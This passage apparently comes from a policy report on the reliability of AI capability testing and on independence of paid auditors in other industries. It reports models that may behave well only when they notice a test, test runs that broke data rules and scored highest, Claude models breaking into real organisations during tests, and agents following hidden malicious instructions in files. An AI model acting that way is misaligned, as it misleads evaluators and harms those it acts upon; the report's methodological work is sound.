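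Leaks also occur inside the test materials. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions an official test agent whose worked examples overlapped with the questions it had to answer. In the flight-delay experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the rules on data, for instance by training on a file meant only for checking results. Those 10 included the seven highest-scoring runs, and excluding all 10 reduced the best score from 0.829 to 0.770. Averages barely changed, but a tester looking for a model's best performance, as elicitation requires, is especially likely to pick a run that broke the rules.

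One remedy is for an independent body to keep the test and run the models on it itself. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began doing this in July 2026 with data it withholds from developers, starting with models that handle both images and text in areas such as genomics. The federal testing centre at NIST also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that the key was making sure models had never seen the questions.

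A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if it has never seen the test before. The International Network warns that cues in a prompt can change a model's behaviour, and that a model can notice them without mentioning it. Anthropic's replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack are among the more direct experiments on this. In them, the model carried on unless it had unambiguous evidence that its targets were real. The replays measured misconduct, so they do not show how much recognising a test would change a model's ability score.

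If a model behaved well whenever it noticed a test, several teams could each get 300 clean runs, but the 1 per cent limit on its failure rate would apply only to situations that look like tests. Testers can check for this by making the same scenario more and less realistic and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Why a repeatable test can still be wrong

A test can give every team that runs it the same wrong result. TAU-bench, for example, counted empty replies as successes. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, more than an agent running GPT-4o.

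Measurement specialists distinguish construct validity, whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure, from external validity, whether the result holds outside the test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka disclosed a weakness in the construct validity of the flight-delay task. The data included each flight's actual departure time, which nobody knows when forecasting a delay. The comparison between agents was still fair because they all had the same data, but the scores do not measure how well any of them could predict delays.

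Testers also tend to assume that models find the same things hard as people do. NIST analysed the results of 22 models on a set of difficult science questions and found only a weak relation between the questions the models found hard and those the question writers had labelled hard. Either the models struggle with different things or the labels were wrong. Either way, a tester who calls a hacking task "expert level" has not shown that a model which solves it can do the other things experts do.

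There is little evidence linking scores to real outcomes. In one of the few direct checks, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran the agents' improved programs on flights from a later year, and only a third of the improvement remained. Coding also allows direct checks, because people can inspect whether a repair works. Stricter checks of SWE-bench Verified found that 24 per cent of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong.

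Some of the best evidence on hacking came by accident, when Claude models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026. The incidents showed that skills measured on simulated networks work on at least some real ones. Nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because the models stumbled on their targets, which may have been unusually weak. For chemistry, DualChem's best models answered about 67 per cent of questions accurately, but that does not establish how much further a novice would get with their help. Only a trial with people could establish that, and such trials can go out of date quickly, as RAND's cyber trial shows.

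So a tester should present a score as one step in an argument. The argument might be that the model solves certain tasks, that experts judged those tasks necessary for an attack, and that novices using the model got further in a trial. Each step needs its own evidence, and repeating the first test strengthens only the first step.

### What official guidance prescribes

NIST's main guidance on running such tests is AI 800-2, which is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as a first public draft, open for comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on the draft and gives outside testers more detail on elicitation.

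The Network wants testers to define exactly what they mean to measure, and which claims the result could support, before they run a test. It recommends preregistration, in which the testing body reviews and approves its planned experiments and a draft of its report before starting work on the model. Preregistration guards against choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. It should also help testers resist a developer who asks for changes later, because they will have a dated record of the original plan.

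For elicitation, the Network asks testers to record every change to prompts and settings, and to keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from those that produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A small suite of 200 tasks might then leave only 50 for the final score, and a result of 70 per cent would have a margin of error of nearly 13 points either way, even if the tasks were independent. The Network accepts that its suggested split is rough and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. Small testers would often do better to tune on other people's tasks and save their own for the final score.

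Besides checking a sample of a grader's marks by hand, testers may use several graders and report how often the graders agree. Testers should keep full records of what the model did and what the grader decided, along with the model version, the hosting provider, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. A second team can then at least see what it failed to copy.

The Network's check for a faulty or weakened hosted model is less convincing. The Network suggests checking that results on the exploratory tasks are broadly consistent with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large discrepancy. Five tasks would reveal a completely broken model, but not one that scored 10 points lower than it should. The check also biases an outside tester towards the developer's figure, since the tester will look hard for mistakes when the scores disagree and may not look at all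 when they match. Running a known model alongside the new one avoids both problems.

The Network's document also leaves out much of what testers of dangerous abilities do. It covers automated tests with fixed questions, but not attacks on safeguards, trials with people, or how to interpret results. It refers readers elsewhere for agents, although many of its practices still apply to them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to work on agents next. A comment from Princeton on the NIST draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argued that accuracy is not enough and that testers should make reliability a separate objective. Evidence from repeated runs supports this, since two models with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they solve the same task twice.

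### The same prompt for every model, or the best prompt for each

The International Network's guidance requires the same scoring rules for every model, but whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts make it easier to see what caused a difference in scores. But a prompt that suits one model may handicap another, as OpenCode handicapped one Qwen model, and the lower score would then reflect the tester's choice of set-up.

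Giving each model its best prompt solves that problem, but the result then depends on how hard the tester tried with each model, and testers usually know some models better than others. Picking the best of many prompts also exaggerates the score. If ten prompts are equally good and each score has an independent chance error of 3.2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average. A tester can remove this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) did this when comparing one harness for all models with the best harness for each, and it kept tasks that shared a grading template in the same set.

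The right choice depends on the decision. A buyer choosing between two models for a product needs to see both tested in the conditions the buyer will use. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what a determined person could get out of it, so the tester should use the best prompt and harness it can find and raise the budget until the score stops rising. A low score with a shared prompt would be weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can change the prompt.

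Testers should report both scores if they can afford to, along with the number of prompts they tried and the time and tokens they spent on each model. A large gap between the scores would show that the model is sensitive to its set-up and that a more skilled tester might get even better performance from it. A body investigating serious harm that can afford only one score should pay for the best prompt and give up the ranking.

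## Joint tests run by national AI institutes

National AI institutes have tested models together since late 2024. Their reports are the closest thing the field has to a comparison between testing laboratories. A testing body needs such comparisons because rerunning its own test can't show whether another competent team would get a different result.

### How laboratories compare themselves

In a proficiency test under ISO/IEC 17043, an organiser sends portions of one sample, such as water containing lead, to many laboratories, and each reports its result before seeing anyone else's. National measurement institutes, which keep each country's standards for quantities such as mass and length, run similar comparisons by sending an object such as a weight from country to country. The organising institute measures the object more than once in case it changes on the way.

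The spread of the answers has two sources. Each laboratory's results vary when it repeats the measurement, and laboratories also differ from one another in ways that repetition does not reveal. The two combine as

(total spread)² = (spread within a laboratory)² + (spread between laboratories)².

William Horwitz, an American food chemist, found that when a substance is present at one part per million, different laboratories' results typically have a standard deviation of about 16 per cent of the value. Repeated results from one laboratory usually vary by only half to two-thirds as much, so a laboratory that judged its accuracy by its own repeats would overestimate it.

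The same could happen in AI testing. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 3 points from chance and 5 points from differences between teams. The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 points, so the margin of error is about 11 points either way. A team working alone would see only the chance variation and report a margin of about 6 points.

The AI equivalent is to have several institutes test the same model without conferring. An open-weight model would suit this better than water because every copy is identical. The organiser could give the institutes identical tasks, software and settings, so that any difference in results beyond chance would point to a mistake or a hidden difference in hosting or scoring. It could instead give them only the question, such as whether the model could help a novice break into a network, and let each institute choose its own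 tasks and elicitation methods. That would show how much the answer depends on the institute, which a government needs to know before acting on one institute's report.

### The early British and American tests

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint reports on two models they had tested before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes tested the same areas with different tasks. To test hacking skills, the American institute gave o1 a set of 40 public challenges. The model solved 45 per cent of them, against 35 per cent for the best of the other models tested. The British institute used a different set, with 47 challenges, and found o1 roughly level with the best other model.

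These findings are consistent, since a gap of four challenges out of 40 could easily be due to chance. But because the tasks differed, nobody can tell how closely the institutes would have agreed on the same test. Having two opinions on each model is useful, but the institutes did not check their measurements against each other's.

The two institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. The White House reportedly asked that new American models be kept from British testers, which shows that the arrangement depends on politics as well as science.

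### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published reports on three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* presents as a proof of concept. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers a multilingual exercise, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a two-part exercise with AI agents.

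| Exercise | Models | Test | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three test suites, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea also ran variations |
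| Agents: hacking, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | 119 public challenges | UK, Australia and the EU AI Office |

In the multilingual exercise, the prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore collected the answers, and both another AI model and speakers of each language at the institutes scored them. The human scorers judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's acceptable. The models generally did slightly worse in other languages than in English, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest. The UK led a separate set of hacking tests.

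The agents in the fraud and data-leak tests could use simulated tools, such as email or a banking service. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group were ambiguous requests, such as one to send information to someone who shared a name with other contacts. Averaged across languages, agents running on the larger model behaved safely in 46 per cent of runs, and those on the smaller model in 23 per cent.

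### How well automated and human scoring agreed

In the multilingual exercise, the automated scorer disagreed with people on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The highest rates were 18.9 per cent for Japanese and 15.0 per cent for Telugu.

An automated scorer can agree with people on most answers and still miss many of the harmful ones. Japan's institute compared human and automated scoring on 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. People judged 81 of one model's answers unacceptable, and the automated scorer caught 41 of them. It caught 11 of the other model's 30. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted, so it agreed with them on 90 and 95 per cent of answers overall. Across languages, it most often missed answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway.

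Automated scorers agreed with people less often when judging agents. Depending on the language, one scorer disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of runs and another on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In Telugu, the scorers disagreed with people on 35 to 40 per cent of runs. A scorer that failed every run would have disagreed on only about a quarter, because people passed about a quarter of them. The automated scores are therefore a poor basis for estimating the pass rate in Telugu.

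Part of the increase since the multilingual exercise may come from better procedure. In that exercise, Japan's scorers could see the automated verdicts while making their own. In the exercise with agents, Singapore kept the automated verdicts on a separate sheet, so scorers were less likely to copy them.

Human scores are not a perfect reference either. Some scorers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Scorers also disagreed about whether an agent had leaked a patient's data by sending it to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

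### Differences that came from the set-up

Translation changed the meaning of some prompts. An English request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds more innocent. Another prompt tested whether a model would help breach the copyright in a T.S. Eliot poem, but Canada's institute pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada.

The automated scorer was also inconsistent between languages. It accepted an English ballad about a gunslinger named Caleb who defended his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version whose hero had an Afghan name. Human scorers differed too. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, so the human scorers may account for up to a fifth.

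When testing agents, the translators also had to decide which parts of the simulated tools to translate. In some Telugu tasks, a model converted a person's name back into English letters, so a tool that needed an exact match could not find it. For the larger model, technical failures on data-leak tasks rose from 1.3 per cent in English to about 14 per cent in Telugu.

Technical failures can also make a model look safer. The smaller model passed more of the data-leak tasks in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute suspected that the model was worse at following hidden malicious instructions in Farsi, and predicted that models would become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A difference between languages could therefore come from the translation, the tool, the scorer, the model's skill or its safety training, and a pass rate alone cannot show which.

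The clearest sign of a difference between institutes appeared by accident in Seah and colleagues' report, where sections by several institutes give different figures for the same English results. The larger model's overall pass rate is 57.1 per cent in Canada's section, 59.5 per cent in Korea's and 60 per cent in France's. On 25 harmless but ambiguous tasks, Australia gives the smaller model 12 per cent (three tasks) and Japan 28 per cent (seven). Japan warned that its labels for the models might not match the other institutes', but its other figures suggest that they do.

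The institutes probably treated unclear cases differently, since all the main results came from a single run in each language. If so, scoring alone produced the 16-point difference, and differences in prompts, software or hosting could widen it. The difference is a reason for caution, but 25 tasks are too few to estimate the usual spread.

The hacking tests came closest to a proper comparison. The British, Australian and EU teams agreed on a common baseline of ten attempts at each challenge, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same basic tools, then divided variations on it among themselves. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. The choice of test suite mattered most. One model solved about two-thirds of the challenges in the InterCode suite but only about a tenth of those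 in the harder Cybench.

Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. That result applies only to the models of 2025, since AISI's later tests found that newer models did benefit from much larger budgets.

Faults in the test environment mattered too. A keyword search found signs of them in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts on InterCode and 13 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one challenge named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that ran the same files would have had the same error in its test.

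### Shared practice, not yet a measure of reproducibility

The exercises mainly built shared practice. Seah and colleagues write that results were not the main focus. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* describes the aim as improving methods, not ranking models.

The institutes ran some tests that could have measured reproducibility. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia ran their own tests in slightly different computing environments, but the published findings do not compare their scores with Singapore's. Vij and colleagues describe repeated runs in English and Japanese as sufficiently consistent but do not say how much the results varied. In the hacking tests, the statistical analysis accounted for the model, temperature, tokens, tools and prompt, but not for which institute ran the test.

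Closing that last gap would take each institute only 790 attempts per model, ten at each of InterCode's 79 challenges. If several institutes ran that baseline in full, each score would have a standard error of at most √(0.25 ÷ 790), or 1.8 percentage points. A difference of more than about 5 points between two institutes' scores would then be good evidence that their set-ups differed.

The shared practice is still worth having. Singapore used one automated scorer in the multilingual exercise, then used two in the exercise with agents and hid their verdicts. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network's members agree that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. They have not agreed how flexible a standard report template should be, which makes it harder for one institute to repeat another's work from the report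 alone.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Most institutes in these exercises scored or analysed answers that another institute had collected. A study published by Adan and colleagues in November 2026 records what each of the Network's ten members did in each exercise.

Design authority is the power to decide what a test measures, including the harms, tasks and scoring rules, while infrastructure authority is control over the resources needed to run it, including the computers, data, funding and access to the model. An institute can therefore write a good test but lack the means to run it. It can also contribute tasks to a test without having a say in how others score them.

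In the table below, each count is out of the exercises in which the institute has a recorded role.

| Institute | Ran models | Led or designed new parts | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| UK | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| France | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| US | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
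| Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya scored and analysed Kiswahili answers in the multilingual exercise, then wrote ten fraud tasks for the exercise with agents. In one task, the agent had to pose as a customer service worker for the phone company Safaricom and ask a customer to change the PIN for M-Pesa, a mobile payment service, through a fake link. Both models refused in English but carried out the task in Telugu. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring rules. The reports record no model runs by Kenya.

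This mattered in practice because Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated scorers were least reliable, and Kenya's staff were well placed to notice the mistakes. But nothing in the reports suggests that Kenya could have changed the scorer and run the test again. Money does not fully explain the pattern, because Canada had a similar role.

Adan and colleagues also examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. Only two gave African researchers control of both design and infrastructure, and both had modest costs. Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition in two African languages, using about 20 hours of computing on high-end processors that a foundation paid for. A South African team studied the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets using university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.

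Masakhane, an African research community, controlled the design of its Uhura project, which translated two tests into six African languages. But it had to run the tests through AI companies' online services, and the companies could end that access. OpenAI provided some free credits, which also created a financial tie. In a Spanish-led study, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, while researchers in Spain designed the method and did the analysis. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so a shortage of computers does not explain why the African hospitals had no part in it.

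In these cases, teams that controlled only the design of their tests never rated higher than partial independence on Adan and colleagues' scale. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat tests. The ratings also depend on how they classify resources. They count a foundation's grant as under the evaluator's control, but a company's computing credits as only partly so. This is reasonable while the grant lasts, but grants also run out.

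The evidence is also limited because the study rests on public documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and the pilot's report names only its three leaders. The documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada were unable to run models or simply agreed to do other work. Twelve projects are too few to establish a general rule, and two of them are Kenya's parts in the joint exercises, so the African cases and the Network's record are not independent evidence of the same pattern.

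Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part, including its scoring. This could be worthwhile even for a small institute that might reasonably prefer to have its few staff write tasks that only it could write. If Kenya and Singapore both ran the Kiswahili tasks, for example, Kenya could check the scoring and the Network could directly compare the two institutes' results.

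## Evidence from other industries where the inspected company pays

The institutes in the joint tests work for governments, so no developer pays them to test its models. Developers will pay many other AI testers and auditors. Under the Illinois law, each large developer will hire its own auditor, and California will let verification organisations charge the companies they assess. AI testing is too new to show how such payments affect findings. Factories, bond issuers and drug makers have paid for checks on their own products for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

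### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to choose and pay an outside firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator.

This system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate that they had to renew every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost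 about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors on 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in 2009 and 2010. The 240 control plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the researchers also based pay on how closely auditors' readings matched the colleges', with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

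The colleges also checked a sample of control plants without warning the auditors. In the control group, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit, and many of these readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. According to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that Duflo co-founded, control-group auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59 per cent did.

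The trial largely rules out the explanation that honest firms were keener to join the scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups at once. Over the whole trial, a firm's readings were about 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance when it worked under the new system than under the old one. Its staff evidently knew how to report accurately and did so when the terms of the job changed.

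About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, a modest fall compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. According to J-PAL, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10 per cent of plants at some point in the year before the trial.

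The trial's sample was too small to separate the effects of random assignment, pooled payment, spot checks and accuracy pay. Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with pooled payment. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. Random assignment would help little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

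Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. The pollution that auditors reported in the treatment group rose sharply when the bonuses began, while reports in the control group stayed flat. But this compares one year with the next, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise.

India has since adopted part of the package. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned at random and forbid them to check their own work. The rules leave the fee to later guidelines and also mention audits that a company commissions. If the fees turn out too low, the trial gives little reason to expect the same improvement.

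The researchers also tested whether more frequent inspection would reduce pollution by itself. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to one of the trial's funders, says that retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled inspections, from two a year to four, at a random half of plants. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. The team attributed this to the several steps that remained between an inspection and a penalty.

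J-PAL considers it reasonable to assume that similar reforms, suitably adapted, would work in other audit markets, but the journal article warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors. That caution is right, because this was one trial in one state and the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. A pool that plants had to pay into might have worked differently, because plants could have lobbied together for lower fees.

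### Ratings, drug trials and unconscious bias

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and its rival S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P also began charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared.

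S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved a typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974 dollars. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Moody's had rated the same bonds, so a general change in the market cannot explain the rise.

Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, however. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, studied the same period and found that agencies paid by issuers came to predict defaults more accurately and earlier than agencies paid by investors. Bonsall attributes this to the contract with the issuer, which gives the agency information that the public does not have. Both studies could be right, since an agency can rate its customers more generously and also know more about them.

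Later evidence on more complicated debts is less reassuring. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with customers, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Kalkar and colleagues write that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Fear for its reputation may restrain an agency when outsiders can judge its work quickly, but outsiders could not easily judge these products until they failed.

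Drug makers pay for many of the clinical trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often as other studies. They also reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, though Cochrane, the medical-evidence network that published the review, rates the evidence for that figure as low quality. Sponsored studies were less likely than others to draw conclusions that matched their results.

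The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. Industry-funded trials did as well as others on most of these checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which drug). A trial can pass every check and still favour its sponsor, for example by comparing the drug with a weak alternative. Drug companies may also be good at choosing which drugs to test, so some of their favourable results may be deserved.

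*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) deals with much of that problem by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Differences in the trials' recorded characteristics did not account for this, but publication bias, in which unfavourable results are less likely to be published, was an important factor. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help, because outsiders can then see which results were never published.

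Some of this bias may be unconscious. In laboratory experiments, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, 2010) found that people's judgements shifted easily towards the side they were associated with. This happened in private as well as in public, even when they had clear incentives to be objective, so they seem to have believed their own biased assessments. If professional testers behave the same way, asking them to declare their good faith will not help much, because they will sincerely believe they are being objective.

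*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* disputes an earlier claim, by Bazerman and others, that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay objective. Self-serving bias disappeared when people playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to pursue the group's goals. Strong professional norms might therefore protect auditors' judgement, although a firm whose main goal was to please clients could make it worse.

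The Gujarat auditors probably misreported knowingly, since the same firms reported differently under different terms. Unconscious bias may matter more in AI testing, which leaves more room for judgement. A tester who hopes for a reassuring answer could stop improving the harness a day early and sincerely believe the model had reached its limit.

### Andersen, Boeing and PIP

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore sometimes audited arrangements it had helped design, and its staff had internal incentives to keep the client satisfied.

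The fees do not prove that consulting caused the failure, because Andersen would have had $25 million in audit fees to lose even if it had sold no consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 nevertheless restricted the services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, also argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt this proposal.

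Boeing's failure with the 737 MAX was different, because most of the inspectors worked for the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers approve work on its behalf, partly because it cannot match the industry's salaries or expertise. Brundage and colleagues report that this delegation expanded until Boeing certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts itself. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total, after software pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor readings.

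In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure from managers, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The surveys show that people with the right knowledge and access may still find it hard to object if their managers can overrule them and control their careers, though they don't show that pressure led anyone to approve the software wrongly. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

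Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, deceived its certifier, the German company TÜV Rheinland, which was not required to inspect it closely. PIP filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and several hundred thousand women around the world received its products. TÜV Rheinland checked the design documents and the quality system. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined the company's business records or ordered tests on the implants. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010.

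The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2017 that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty under EU law to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that something was wrong. The EU's newer rules require certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test product samples.

This case is a warning for people who want to copy older inspection systems. A proposal in Tech Policy Press recommends the German TÜV associations as a model for AI. They grew out of a group of businessmen who began inspecting steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865, and their long record with boilers and cars is a good argument for outside inspection. But PIP's certifier, which belonged to the same tradition, failed because it examined the paperwork and not the implants. An auditor who reads an AI company's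 safety procedures without testing a model could make the same mistake.

### Remedies and their effects

Governments and industries have tried several ways to make inspectors less dependent on the companies they inspect, which differ in who chooses the inspector and who pays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | A random draw | A central pool |
| US company audits | The audited company | The audited company, which also funds the auditors' overseer |
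| UK skilled-person review | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The reviewed firm |
| Health Effects Institute | The institute, which chooses researchers | The US government and vehicle makers |
| US resident nuclear inspectors | The regulator | The regulator, which recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that registers, inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. Companies and stockbrokers must pay a yearly fee to fund it, and the SEC approves its budget. Its inspections provide the spot checks of the Gujarat package, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the system lacks the package's random assignment and pooled payment.

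Some evidence suggests that these inspections help. For years, some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect accounting firms in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than those the PCAOB could not inspect. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Brundage and colleagues also report that PCAOB inspectors have continued to find carelessness and box-ticking.

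Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), can order a review of a firm by an independent expert, known as a "skilled person". The firm always pays, whether the FCA appoints the reviewer or the firm does so with the FCA's approval. The FCA sets the questions, so the firm cannot narrow the review to avoid the problem. The arrangement is easy to copy because it needs no new fund. But the FCA uses it selectively, often after it already has concerns, and there is little evidence on whether reviewers whom firms nominate are more lenient.

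The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results, and the sponsors control neither. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings. The institute therefore published a result that went against the interests of some of its funders, though one example cannot prove that the structure works.

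The institute's sponsors also have opposing interests, which probably helps keep it independent. A finding biased towards car makers would annoy the government, and one biased against them would annoy the car makers. A fund financed only by AI companies would lack that balance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. These resident inspectors can walk around the plant and talk to the staff without an appointment. The commission limits each inspector's stay at a site, currently to seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. The plant has no say over their pay or promotion, whereas Boeing does for its own authorised staff.

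Inspectors who are always on site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had developed over several years while resident inspectors were working there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own review found that both it and the operator had missed warning signs.

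Rotation alone also seems to do little. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years, but the audit reports were still unreliable because the plants also chose the next auditor. Rotation probably helps more in the nuclear case, where the regulator chooses the replacement.

### What carries over to AI

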